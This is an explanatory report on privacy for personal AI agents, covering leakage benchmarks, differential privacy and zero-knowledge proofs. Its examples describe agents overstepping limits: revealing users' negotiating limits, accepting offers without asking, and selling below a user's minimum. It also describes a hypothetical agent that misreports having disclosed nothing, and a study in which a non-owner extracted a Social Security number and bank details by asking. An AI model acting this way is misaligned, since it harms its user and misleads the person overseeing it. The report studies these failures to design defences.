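| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

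Nearly all the agents completed nearly all the tasks, so completing a task does not show that an agent was discreet. The software around the model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5 leaked on a third of tasks in one program and more than two-fifths in another. An agent that does a task once without leaking may leak when it repeats the task, which is worrying for weekly errands.

Agents leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time on average, but personal preferences 84.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents are more careful with information that people usually consider sensitive. A card number looks sensitive wherever it appears, whereas "Ana would pay 70 euros" is useful only to someone bargaining with her. A personal agent's profile is mostly information of the second kind.

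These rates don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use. The researchers kept only tasks that had already made a trial agent leak. They also worded many of them to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents.

An agent can avoid leaks by withholding too much, so a fair test must also count omissions. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 599 people about what agents had wrongly revealed or left out, again in situations chosen because models leak in them. Language models then scored new responses using these judgments as a guide. With an added instruction to protect privacy, GPT-5.5's leak rate fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and it omitted needed information about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but its omissions rose from 10.8% to 16.5%.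 If Ana's agent left out needed information, she might get a space on the third floor.

People agreed only 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked anything. Reasonable people therefore disagree about some of what the benchmark counts as errors, and no general model of privacy norms could get those cases right for everyone. An agent should learn its own user's rules about disclosure, as it learns their other preferences.

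The other party may also be looking for secrets to exploit. According to *Loyal Agents*, ordinary norms and fixed filters don't capture this threat. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, put 17 open-weight models into simulated negotiations over refunds, deposits and sales. The models revealed their user's limit in 2–80% of episodes, depending on the model. In one episode, a telecom company offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and the company settled at $145.

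Liu used a simple rule-based agent to measure how much the user loses when the agent states the user's limit. Without stating it, the agent obtained an average of 70% of the gain available above the limit. It obtained nothing when it added one sentence stating the limit and kept the same strategy otherwise. Liu had programmed the other side to exploit any limit it learned. Language models today often fail to do this, so a real counterpart might have left the user with some of the gain.

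Liu's simulated users also set two thresholds for offers. The agent could accept an offer above the higher one alone, had to ask about offers between the two, and could never accept one below the lower. Robb seems to have expected something like this from Muse. In 2–23% of episodes, though, Liu's models accepted a middle-range offer without asking or shared a protected document without approval. For one model, Liu added program code that blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosures, because it didn't inspect messages. Similar code could have kept Muse from selling Robb's item below his minimum, but keeping it from telling a buyer that he would take less would have required a separate check on outgoing text.

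People can sometimes get private information from someone else's agent just by asking. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the owner asked an agent for emails from the owner's mailbox and received a Social Security number and a bank account number, which nobody had marked as secret. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents also become more likely to share sensitive facts after seeing other agents do so. If 200 agents in Ana's block discuss late music and several explain their users' sleep problems, hers may start sharing her reasons too.

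### Information about other people

Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading its user's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". The agent's profile of its user is likely to keep some of this information. OpenClaw's file about the user, for example, has a place for relationships.

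Suppose Ana's neighbour Tom, who rents a parking space, writes to her that he is getting divorced and will move out in June. Ana's agent may reasonably suggest that she ask Tom about the space. But if it tells his landlord that the space will come free because Tom is leaving, it has used Ana's permission to reveal something that was Tom's to tell. Tom told Ana as a friend and didn't agree to have his news used in negotiations with his landlord.

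The agent should therefore apply a stricter default to facts about other people. It can use them to advise its own user, but should pass them on only if the person has agreed or would plainly expect it, as when Ana's sister asks her to book a table for them both. Ana can waive only her own privacy, so she can't authorize the agent to share facts about Tom. When the association wants only the number of households that mind late music, the agents can also protect residents by adding random statistical noise to their reports.

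### What the provider can see

None of this limits what the agent's provider learns. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) observes that once an agent has broad access to email, calendars and purchases, its user no longer controls which information it uses for a task, or what else it infers. Four arrangements could limit what the provider learns, to different degrees.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What the user still has to trust |
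|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Potentially everything the agent has read or stored | The provider's rules and staff |
| Processing on the user's device | Only what the device sends out | The software, and the security of the device |
| Protected hardware in the cloud | In principle, only encrypted data | The chip's maker and the program running on it |
| A profile the user can move | Whatever the user chooses to hand over | Every service that has received a copy |

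Muse and dots use cloud storage. Their separate cloud computers keep users apart, but the machines still belong to the provider or its supplier.

Storing the profile on the user's own machine protects it less if the language model runs elsewhere. OpenClaw keeps its file about the user locally, but if the user has chosen a cloud model, the company running that model receives the file's contents at the start of every session. A model on the device would avoid this. *Personal Intelligence* (Montes, 2026) notes that such models now run at acceptable speed on consumer hardware, though they are smaller than the best cloud models. Even with a local model, the agent has to contact websites, and Shahriar and colleagues cite research showing that someone watching the network can infer a user's traits from an agent's traffic.

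Protected hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that is designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading its contents. The user's device can check which program is running before it sends any data. This lets a large model use the profile without showing it to the provider's staff, and two agents could also bargain inside such hardware. But it protects the data only from people outside the program, and would not stop the program itself from sending Ana's address to a buyer.

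Operating systems can also restrict agents. In October 2026 Apple announced new controls for Macs, saying that agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. A columnist had reported that Muse read notifications on his Mac without his permission. Meta replied that users have to turn on this access themselves, in two separate places.

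### What deletion cannot undo

Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still knows where he lives. Withdrawing access also doesn't remove what an agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card reads all past transactions within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. OpenAI lets users stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received. Users can request deletion, although their rights depend on where they live. Meta lets Muse users delete their message history and other information.

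If Ana asks her agent to forget the pregnancy, deleting one entry is not enough. The midwife's visits are still in the calendar, Ana's original message may be in a log, and the agent may have stored a conclusion such as "needs a wide ground-floor space until the baby can walk". A model trained on her conversations may also retain the fact.

Ana also needs two separate commands for forgetting, one for "this is no longer true" and one for "erase this and everything you concluded from it". The first marks an old entry as replaced, which suits a change of mind about music, but a secret marked that way is still in the file for anyone who opens it.

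Not collecting a fact protects the user better than deleting it later. She could show the agent only that she is busy on Tuesday morning, without the word "midwife". But seeing the midwife's visit could have prompted the agent to check her view on late music. The agent will have to ask her questions more often if she lets it see less.

### Profiles that users can edit and move

Researchers at Amazon have built a system that keeps the profile with the user. In Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, the profile is a list of interests in plain language, such as "indie folk music with acoustic arrangements". A personal agent derives the list from what the user has read and gives each interest a weight. To rank an article c, the system compares it with every interest dₖ:

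score(c) = Σ wₖ × similarity(dₖ, c)

Here wₖ is the weight of interest k. The agent combines the weighted interests into a list of numbers and sends it to a news site or bookshop, which returns the closest matches. The provider never receives the reading history, but if the numbers match articles about newborn babies, it can guess that the user has or is expecting a baby. The system therefore protects the reading history better than the preferences inferred from it.

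On data from a news service and a book site, the method ranked items better than the alternatives it was compared with, though it learned each profile only from that user's history. Li and colleagues then edited the profiles of 100 news readers. Recommendations included a newly added interest in 88% of cases and still included a deleted one in 15%. A deleted topic can still appear because the formula scores articles by their similarity to the interests that remain. If Ana deletes "newborn care" but keeps "local politics", an article about the town's nursery places may still score highly. Li and colleagues have not modelled dislikes, so she can't yet tell the system to leave such articles out.

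The design should also let one profile work with many providers if they all describe their content in the same numerical form. Li and colleagues haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that companies may prefer to use their own forms.

Montes proposes a broader portable profile that would hold preferences and constraints, the evidence for each, and the conditions for rechecking it. The user would control the profile and share only the part relevant to a given task. The proposal doesn't specify what format services would exchange. Ana let one agent buy bus tickets without asking because of her experience with it, so if she moves her profile to a new agent, that agent should probably have to earn the permission again. Any notes about Tom would move with the profile too, unless she removes them.

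### Who supplies the protector

Checking every request for data is tedious, so users may delegate that as well. In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, the legal scholars Pasquale and Carter (2025) consider agents that would read companies' privacy terms and reject the objectionable ones. They expect such agents to help, but worry about who will supply them. Firms that depend on data could build lenient agents and promote them heavily, and app stores could rank stricter ones lower. A disloyal agent might play down the risks of a contract, or collect data itself while claiming to need it to explain the terms. Pasquale and Carter point to search engines, where paid and unpaid results have become harder to tell apart over time.

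One reply is that users can switch agents. After his trouble with Muse, Robb began testing Grok Bot, a rival agent. A portable profile would make switching easier because the new agent wouldn't have to learn everything again. It would also let a small company or a non-profit compete without years of data. Pasquale and Carter want the law to support this by requiring firms to let customers give outside agents access to their accounts. They note that a threatening letter from a large company can currently be enough to shut down a small developer.

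Competition corrects only the faults that users can see. Robb noticed because a stranger came to his door, but a user whose agent clicked on the union's registration link and then reported that it had disclosed nothing would have no reason to switch. Moving preferences to a new provider also doesn't delete the old provider's copy. Pasquale and Carter therefore think government will have to intervene too. Their options include licensing these agents, publicly funded alternatives, and a legal duty to act in the user's interest. They also mention a European proposal that would make suppliers disclose conflicts of interest before a user signs up, but they doubt that many people would read the disclosure.

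Another of Pasquale and Carter's concerns would remain even if every agent were loyal. A bank might offer each customer a small discount for permission to track their activity in other apps. Ana's agent could correctly advise her that the discount is worth more to her than her data, and 200 other agents could correctly give their users the same advice. The bank would then have a detailed picture of the whole block for a fraction of its value. As a starting point for debate, they suggest requiring firms to pay people at least 66% of their data's expected value, though they foresee that firms would hire experts to make the estimate of that value as low as possible.

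## Reporting preferences to a group with differential privacy

The residents' association in Ana's block is considering quiet hours from 22:00 and wants to know how many of the 200 households are in favour. It doesn't need to know which ones, but an exact total can still reveal a household's answer. If the association publishes a total of 120, and a neighbour who has asked everyone except Ana counted 119, the neighbour now knows that Ana is in favour. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the same attack with two published totals, one for everyone in a medical database and one for everyone except a Mr X.

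Adding random error, or noise, to the total would leave the neighbour unsure. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives.

### What the definition promises

An algorithm A satisfies differential privacy with a privacy budget of ε (epsilon) if

P[A(x) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε × P[A(x′) ∈ Z]

for every set of possible outputs Z and every two sets of data, x and x′, that differ in only one person's data. Here, x could contain Ana's real answer and x′ the opposite one, with the other 199 answers the same. If ε is 0.1, no published result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with one answer as with the other. A smaller ε means more privacy and less accuracy. At zero, the result would not depend on anyone's answer and would be useless.

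The limit holds whatever the reader already knows, so it protects Ana even from the neighbour with the other 199 answers. But it covers only what her own data adds to the result. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The study may raise a smoker's insurance premiums whether or not he took part in it. Similarly, if a poll finds that nearly all families with babies want quiet, a neighbour who sees a pram outside Ana's door can guess her view even if she didn't answer the poll.

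Each further result also uses up some of the privacy budget. Dwork and Roth warn that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever method protects the data. No standard budget suits every case. NIST, the American standards institute, completed guidelines for evaluating differential privacy in March 2025, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

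### Who adds the noise

In the central model, every agent sends its user's true answer to a trusted collector, such as the association's secretary, who adds noise to the total before publishing it. One household can change the total by at most 1, so the noise can be small. It is usually drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε at 1.1, the published total would typically be off by about 1.3 households. The secretary still sees every answer, though, and so does anyone who breaks into the secretary's computer.

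In the local model, each agent adds noise to its own answer before sending it, so Ana doesn't have to trust the association. However, the total is much less accurate because it contains 200 separate pieces of noise. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) treats the choice between such models as a question of whom people trust with the raw data.

### Randomised response in Ana's building

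The simplest local method is randomised response, which survey researchers developed in the 1960s for sensitive questions. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, a paper about a system that Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, explain it with the question "Are you a member of the Communist party?" For the quiet hours, each agent would do the following:

1. It flips a coin in secret. If the coin comes up heads, it reports its user's true answer.
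2. If the coin comes up tails, it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever its user wants.

An agent therefore reports the truth with probability 3/4: half the time deliberately, and a quarter of the time because its random answer happens to be true. A "yes" is three times as likely from a household that wants quiet as from one that doesn't, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

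Suppose 120 of the 200 households want quiet. On average, 90 of them will report "yes", as will 20 of the other 80, for a total of 110. The association knows how often the coins change an answer, so it can correct for this. If Y is the share of "yes" reports, the estimated share of households that want quiet is

2(Y − 0.25) = 2(0.55 − 0.25) = 0.60

The standard error of this estimate is

2 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.07

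or 7 percentage points. (This is the usual survey formula, which treats the households as a sample from a larger population. The coins alone account for 6.1 points.) With 20,000 households, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

A "yes" from Ana's agent triples the odds that she wants quiet. A neighbour who thought the chance was 20% would now think it was 43%. That is a real loss of privacy, but Ana can still say that the coin produced the answer.

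The association can choose other odds. To reach a given ε, an agent should report the truth with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), and the correction changes to match.

| ε | Chance that a report is true | Standard error, 200 households | Standard error, 20,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 71 points | 7.1 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| 1.1 | 75% | 7.0 points | 0.7 points |
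| 2.0 | 88% | 4.6 points | 0.5 points |

Strong local privacy therefore works poorly in a single building. Even at an epsilon of 1.1, the noise would put the wrong side ahead about one time in five in the earlier vote on late music, where 110 households were against and 90 in favour. Breaking the results down by floor makes this worse, with a standard error of 22 points for a floor of 20 households. The central model has a milder form of the same problem. Howarth notes that small groups tend to stand out, so they may need more noise.

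The coin flips belong in ordinary program code. If a language model chose the "random" answers itself, nobody could say what ε was.

### Asking the same question again

The association may want to repeat its poll every month, since people change their minds. If Ana's agent flips new coins each time, the budgets add up. Ten reports at ln 3 each use a total budget of about 11, so in the worst case they multiply the odds about her answer by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who collected the ten reports and took the majority answer would get hers right 92% of the time, provided it had stayed the same. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova calculate that if 75 of 100 reports are "yes", the chance of the true answer being "no" is about 1 in 10²⁴.

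The agent could instead spread a budget of 1.1 over the ten polls. Each report would then have an ε of 0.11, and the standard error for the building would rise to 64 points.

*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers who examined Apple's data collection found that its total ε could become unreasonably large within fairly short periods. Apple also took steps to make it hard to combine one person's reports, which may have protected users in ways that ε doesn't measure.

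RAPPOR flips the coins once, stores the noisy answer, and reuses it whenever the same question comes up, so ten reports reveal no more than one. A fixed answer could help someone recognise the same user over time, so RAPPOR also adds fresh noise to the stored answer before each report.

This works well for someone whose view never changes. But if Ana's agent keeps sending the answer it stored in January, the association will never count her new view. If it creates a second noisy answer after the birth, the switch may reveal that her view changed. Without the second layer of noise, her reports before and after April would differ with probability 5/8, and a difference could only mean that her true answer had changed. An observer would then learn roughly when something happened in her life, even without knowing what she wanted before or wants now. The second layer makes the timing harder to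 detect, but an observer with enough reports can average out the added noise.

Related questions cause a similar problem. Noisy answers about Saturday parties, Sunday music and barking dogs would each add some evidence about whether Ana has begun to care about sleep. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova give the extreme case of a system that asks people every day for their age in days. The true answer changes each time, so the agent never reuses a stored answer, but together the noisy answers reveal the date of birth.

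Questions with many possible answers need a further precaution. If the association asks at which of 24 half-hours quiet should begin, a user who keeps changing their mind could end up with 24 stored answers and a total budget of 24ε. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi and Palamidessi, 2022) reduces this total by having each device sort the possible answers at random into a few groups and report only the group that contains the user's answer. With two groups, the total can't exceed 2ε, however often the user changes their mind. Because different devices group the answers differently, the collector can still estimate how popular each answer is. The method doesn't help with the yes-or-no question about quiet hours, which already has only two answers.

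### Spending the budget on changes

Most households want the same thing this month as last month, so if the association asks all of them again, it uses up privacy budget and learns little. Several methods save the budget for when preferences have changed.

Joseph and colleagues propose a method called THRESH, in which the association publishes an estimate and keeps it until enough agents vote that it is out of date. In each period, an agent compares its user's recent data with the data from the last update and casts a noisy vote on whether to update again. An agent that sees a large difference votes for an update in every period, while one that sees a small difference does so only occasionally, to avoid using up its budget. If enough agents vote for an update, all the agents send new noisy reports. Each agent may use its real data only a limited number of times, after which it sends only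 noise.

The cap guarantees privacy however people behave, but the estimates are accurate only under three assumptions. People must belong to groups whose members' data follow the same pattern, those patterns must change rarely, and each person must supply enough data in every period. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an error of α requires about 1/α² observations per person in each period and fewer than εα√n changes in total, where n is the number of people. With an error of 10 points and an ε of 1.1, each household must supply about 100 observations per period, and there can be at most one change among 200 households or 15 among 20,000. A phone can record 100 uses of an app in a month, but Ana won't form 100 separate opinions about quiet hours. THRESH also tracks changes across groups rather than in individuals, so if Ana is the only person in the building to change her mind, the other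 agents have no reason to vote for an update.

*Amplification by Shuffling* (Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each person's yes-or-no answer changes at most k times, which fits individual preferences better. Its method works with changes in the answers instead of the answers themselves. For example, Ana might want quiet after the birth in April, but stop minding the noise in October because the baby sleeps through it.

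| Quarter | Does Ana want quiet? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | No | 0 |
| April to June | Yes | +1 |
| July to September | Yes | 0 |
| October to December | No | −1 |

Adding up Ana's changes so far gives her current answer, and adding up the changes for all households gives the number that want quiet. Here k is 2, so Ana's answer can change at most twice. At the start of the year, the agent picks one of these two possible changes at random and ignores the other. It also decides at random whether to report each quarter, each half-year or once at the end of the year. Each report is either +1 or −1. If the chosen change happened during the period, the report is more likely than not to match it. Otherwise the agent flips a fair coin to decide which to send. It reports on schedule even when nothing has changed, so the timing of its reports doesn't reveal whether Ana's answer changed.

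To make up for the changes that agents ignore, the association has to multiply the reports by k, the number of changes allowed. This also multiplies the noise, so the error grows in proportion to k. In *Randomize the Future*, Ohrimenko, Wirth and Wu (2021) coordinated the noise that an agent adds to its different reports, so that the error grows only with the square root of k. Allowing four changes instead of one then doubles the error rather than quadrupling it.

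Even this better method needs many people to be accurate. With an ε of 1, four quarters and two changes per household, the formula of Ohrimenko and colleagues gives a maximum error of about 84 households out of 200, or 840 out of 20,000, with 95% confidence. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so these figures only indicate the scale. An error of 4% could be acceptable for a town, but an error of 42% would make the result almost useless to the association.

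The designers also have to choose k in advance. If they set it too low, agents ignore some real changes and the totals become less accurate, although nobody loses privacy. A high value adds noise to everyone's reports to accommodate a few people who change often. Since surveys only roughly show how often preferences change, a cautious association might start with a high value and lower it in later years.

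A simpler approach is for each agent to skip some polls. *Privacy Preserving Stream Analytics* (Le Quoc, Beck and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which every device decides at random whether to take part in a round and uses randomised response if it does. An agent that answers three monthly polls out of ten has a total privacy loss of about 3.3 instead of 11. Fewer households answer each of the association's polls, but their answers are up to date.

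### Mixing the reports

Le Quoc and colleagues also send the reports through intermediaries that hide who sent them. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues proved how much this can help. If a service removes the names from the reports and shuffles them before the collector sees them, each report is hidden among the others, and the same noise gives stronger protection. For at least 1,000 reports with a local budget ε₀ below 0.5, the budget after shuffling is at most

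12 × ε₀ × √(ln(1/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of reports and δ is a very small probability, the margin the definition now allows. With 20,000 households, an ε₀ of 0.4 and a δ of one in a million, the budget falls to about 0.13. The association could instead add less noise for the same protection.

Ana then has to trust the shuffling service not to work with the association, though she doesn't have to show it her true answer. The reports must also look alike. If her agent were the only one to use a certain format, removing her name wouldn't hide which report was hers. This particular result doesn't cover a building of 200 households, but several buildings could pool their reports.

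### Rankings and votes

Suppose the association asks each household to rank five possible closing times for parties. The Borda method, a common way to count rankings, gives four points to a voter's first choice, three to the second, and so on down to zero. *Aggregating Votes with Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows how much such a ballot can change when voters protect it by adding Laplace noise to each score. With an ε of 1, a ballot of 2, 3, 4, 1 and 0 points might become 26.6, −45.2, 6.3, −7.3 and −1.5.

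Averaged over 200 households, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points per option on a scale of 0 to 4. It would hide most real differences between options. A ballot needs much more noise than a yes-or-no answer because one voter can change all five scores.

Wang and colleagues propose two better methods. In one, the agent picks a single option at random, with higher-ranked options more likely, and reports a noisy version of that choice. In the other, it reports a random set of options, chosen so that sets with higher total scores are more likely. In their experiments, these methods cut the error by about half on average. The error still rises steeply with the number of options, so an association that wants private rankings should keep its list short.

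A trusted counter can use far less noise, but a differentially private vote will still sometimes produce the wrong winner. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy*, explain that the result has to be partly random, with every option keeping some chance of winning. Otherwise there would be a point at which a single vote switched the result with certainty, which the definition forbids. One of their methods draws the winner at random, with the odds depending on the scores. For two options and an ε of ln 3, it works out as follows:

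| Votes | Odds that the majority wins |
|---|---|
| 101 to 99 | 3 to 1 |
| 110 to 90 | 59,049 to 1 |

The randomness therefore matters only in close votes, but those are the ones people are most likely to dispute. With more options, an ordinary voting rule can always elect the option that beats each of the others head to head, if there is one, and never elect an option when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Li and colleagues prove that a private rule can meet each of these standards only approximately, and that coming closer to one limits how closely it can meet the other.

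Residents might accept that random noise, added for privacy, could change the result of a poll that helps the association decide what to propose. They would probably not accept this in a binding vote, where the side that lost 99 to 101 could be declared the winner. A secret ballot with an exact count suits binding votes better, even though a determined neighbour could sometimes work out one household's vote from the total.

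### False reports

A dishonest agent has more influence on a poll when the honest agents add noise to their reports than it would if they reported without noise. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, explain that each noisy report contains little information, so the collector has to magnify all the reports to recover the true total. This also magnifies any false report sent without noise.

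Suppose a town of 20,000 households holds the poll on quiet hours, and 200 households that don't want them try to make the "yes" side look stronger.

| What the 200 agents do | Estimated share rises by |
|---|---|
| Claim that their users want quiet, then flip the coins honestly | 1 point |
| Always send "yes", when ε is 1.1 | 1.5 points |
| Always send "yes", when ε is 0.1 | 10.5 points |

Stronger privacy therefore makes the poll easier to manipulate. Cheu and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every local method in which each person sends one message independently of the others. If m of the n participants are dishonest, they can add an error on the order of m/(εn) to a yes-or-no poll, and the error can be larger for questions with many possible answers.

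The attackers don't need to lie about what they want. In Ana's building, 80 households oppose quiet hours. If 20 of them told their agents always to send "no", the expected estimate of support would fall from 60% to 55%, even though each of those agents would be reporting its household's real opinion.

Rankings are even more vulnerable to fake reports. With Laplace noise, a forged ballot that gives one option 26 points looks much like an honest one. Attackers can also target options that are close in the ranking. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* that a limited number of fake users could change the order this way, and that recent defences that work well against cruder attacks were inadequate against theirs.

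The association can prevent fake users more easily than a website can, because it knows which households exist and can accept one report from each. To stop real households from skipping the noise, the association could require software that proves it is running unaltered, or a zero-knowledge proof that the agent added the noise correctly. Cheu and colleagues also recommend shuffling or secure multi-party computation, in which participants compute a total together without revealing their answers to each other. Both need less noise for the same privacy, so correcting for the noise magnifies a false report less.

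None of this detects an honest mistake that many agents share. Polling more households averages out the random noise but not the mistake, so the association would still need to ask a sample of residents directly.

### Learning from many users

Differential privacy also suits developers who want to learn what people generally prefer. An agent like CAPE needs the patterns across other people's profiles, not any one person's profile. A developer could add noise when estimating those patterns, while each user's own agent keeps an exact profile of that user.

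Recent research has mainly applied this to the comparisons that developers use to train language models, in which a person marks the better of two replies to the same request. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies randomised response to that mark, which sometimes reverses it before the learning program receives it, so the person never has to reveal their real choice to the developer.

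Protecting only the choice may not be enough. If Ana asks two versions of an assistant about morning sickness, her question reveals far more than which reply she liked. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that much recent research treats the request and the replies as public. The paper aims to protect them as well as the choice.

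Differential privacy can reduce a model's quality only slightly. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained with a strict privacy limit performed about as well as models trained without one, across several benchmarks and model families. The method, PrivDPO, is a private version of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

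However, PrivDPO protects single comparisons and leaves the protection of whole users to future work. This matters for a personal agent, which might collect hundreds of comparisons from Ana in a year. Together, like monthly polls, they could reveal what the protection hides in each one. The paper also leaves feedback from longer conversations to future work, though a personal agent receives mostly that kind.

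### Dealing with one other party

The method doesn't help when the other party needs to know what Ana herself wants. A garage owner can't average her request for a space from March with 199 other people's requests. If her agent used randomised response, it would give the owner a false answer a quarter of the time, and she might pay for a space she didn't ask for.

Using less noise doesn't solve the problem. For a yes-or-no answer to be right 99% of the time, ε would have to be about 4.6, and the answer could then multiply the owner's odds about what Ana wants by 99. A message that reliably tells the owner what Ana wants must depend heavily on what she wants, and differential privacy limits that dependence. In a deal like this, Ana's agent has to rely on the disclosure check instead.

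## Proving that a condition is met with zero-knowledge proofs

The disclosure check keeps Ana's limit of 70 euros out of every message to a garage owner. But an owner with one free space may want assurance that she can pay 50 euros a month before holding it for her. A message saying so gives no assurance, because any agent could write it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's agent can use one to show that a limit fixed in advance is at least 50 euros, without revealing the limit.

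*Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon, 2025) defines the three properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that an agent with a true statement convinces an owner who follows the procedure. Soundness means that an agent without the knowledge it claims to have almost always fails to convince the owner. Zero knowledge means that the owner learns nothing about the secret from the exchange, because the owner could have written out an identical-looking one alone, without the secret.

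### The parking proof

The agent starts with a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes a secret number without showing it. All the arithmetic here is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The agent and the owner both know two base numbers, 2 and 3. Their powers repeat after 11 steps (both have order 11), so exponents count modulo 11. Amounts are in tens of euros, which makes Ana's limit 7. The agent picks 4 as a random number and sends the owner

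2⁷ × 3⁴ = 18 (mod 23)

The 18 doesn't reveal the limit, because every limit from 0 to 100 euros produces 18 when combined with some random number. For example, 2⁹ × 3¹ is also 18.

The agent next proves that it can open the commitment, meaning that it knows a limit and a random number that produce 18:

1. It picks two new random numbers, 3 and 5, and sends 2³ × 3⁵ = 12.
2. The owner replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, in this case 2.
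3. The agent answers with 3 + 2 × 7 = 17 and 5 + 2 × 4 = 13, which are 6 and 2 modulo 11.
4. The owner checks that 2⁶ × 3² equals 12 × 18². Both sides equal 1.

An agent that knows the numbers passes every time, but one that doesn't can prepare for only one challenge, because correct answers to two would reveal the numbers. It therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of passing. For example, if the challenge had been 3, the correct answers would have been 2 and 6. Subtracting the earlier answers from these gives −4 and 4. Since −4 is 7 modulo 11, the limit is 7 and its random number is 4. For the same reason, an honest agent must pick new random numbers for each proof. If it reused 3 and 5, the owner could do this subtraction and learn that Ana would pay 70 euros.

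The owner learns nothing from the exchange itself, because anyone who expected the challenge to be 2 could have chosen the answers 6 and 2 first, then used them to calculate the opening message of 12, without knowing Ana's limit.

To compare the limit with the price, the owner divides 18 by 2⁵, which is 9 modulo 23, and gets 2. This equals 2² × 3⁴, so it is a commitment to 7 − 5 = 2 with the same random number. (That the commitment is also 2 is a coincidence.) The agent now has to show that the number inside isn't negative. A range proof does this by building the number out of binary digits. In binary, 2 is 10, so the agent commits to a 1 and a 0 separately:

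2¹ × 3¹ = 6 and 2⁰ × 3² = 9

The owner checks that 6² × 9 is 2 modulo 23, squaring the 6 because the first digit counts double. The agent still has to prove that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1, without revealing which. For each digit it runs two proofs, one that the digit is 0 and one that it is 1. It fakes the false one by choosing that proof's challenge in advance. The owner sends a single challenge, and the challenges in the two proofs must add up to it. The agent can therefore fake one proof but not both, and the owner can't tell which one it faked.

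If Ana's limit were 40 euros, the difference would be −1, which is 10 modulo 11, and two binary digits can't represent 10 because they only go up to 3. Because of that maximum, the owner also learns from this proof that her limit is at most 80 euros. With 32 digits, the upper bound would be too high for the owner to learn anything from it.

Numbers this small give no security. Anyone can find by trial that 3⁷ is 2 modulo 23, and an agent that knows this can open the commitment 18 as a limit of 90 euros even if it committed to a different limit. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly find such an exponent. They also usually calculate the challenge from the agent's own messages with a hash function, which turns any data into an unpredictable number. The owner then doesn't have to be online to send a challenge.

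The owner still learns that the limit is at least 50 euros. If the agent agreed to prove any true statement of this kind, the owner could ask about 60, 70 and 80 euros in turn, and a first refusal at 80 would show that Ana's limit is between 70 and 80. The agent should give only one proof, for a price that the owner has already named and Ana would accept.

### What an agent can usefully prove

The owner learns very little from the parking proof alone, because the agent chose the committed number and could have committed to 1,000 euros. The proof becomes useful when someone the owner trusts has signed the commitment. Ana's signature would show that she authorised the price, and her bank's could show that she has the money.

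| What the agent proves | What the proof relies on | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| It may act for Ana | A mandate she signed | Her other instructions |
| Its offer is within her limit | A commitment inside the mandate | The limit |
| She lives in the block | A credential from the residents' association | Which household is hers |
| It added noise to a poll answer as promised | Committed and public coin flips | Her answer |

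An ordinary digital signature is enough for the first of these if nothing in the mandate is secret. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for logins, so that users can give agents limited permissions that others can check. Zero-knowledge proofs help once the mandate contains a secret. Ana could sign a statement that her agent may rent a parking space until 31 March for up to the amount in the commitment. The agent would show the owner this mandate and prove that 50 euros is within the limit, but it couldn't produce a valid proof for 80 euros. If Matt Robb had signed his minimum price this way, a buyer who asked for a proof would have found that Muse had no authority to go $100 lower.

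The agent's ordinary program code, rather than its language model, should handle the signatures and proofs. *SS-ZKR* (Touheed, 2026) cites a prototype in which agents from different organisations identified themselves with digital credentials. In that prototype, language models were unreliable at managing the security steps.

Credentials can also show that a real person is behind an agent. South discusses these as personhood credentials. In a poll of Ana's block, her agent could prove that it represents one of the 200 households without revealing which one. To prevent a household from voting twice, the proof would have to include a tag that stays the same for that household throughout that poll.

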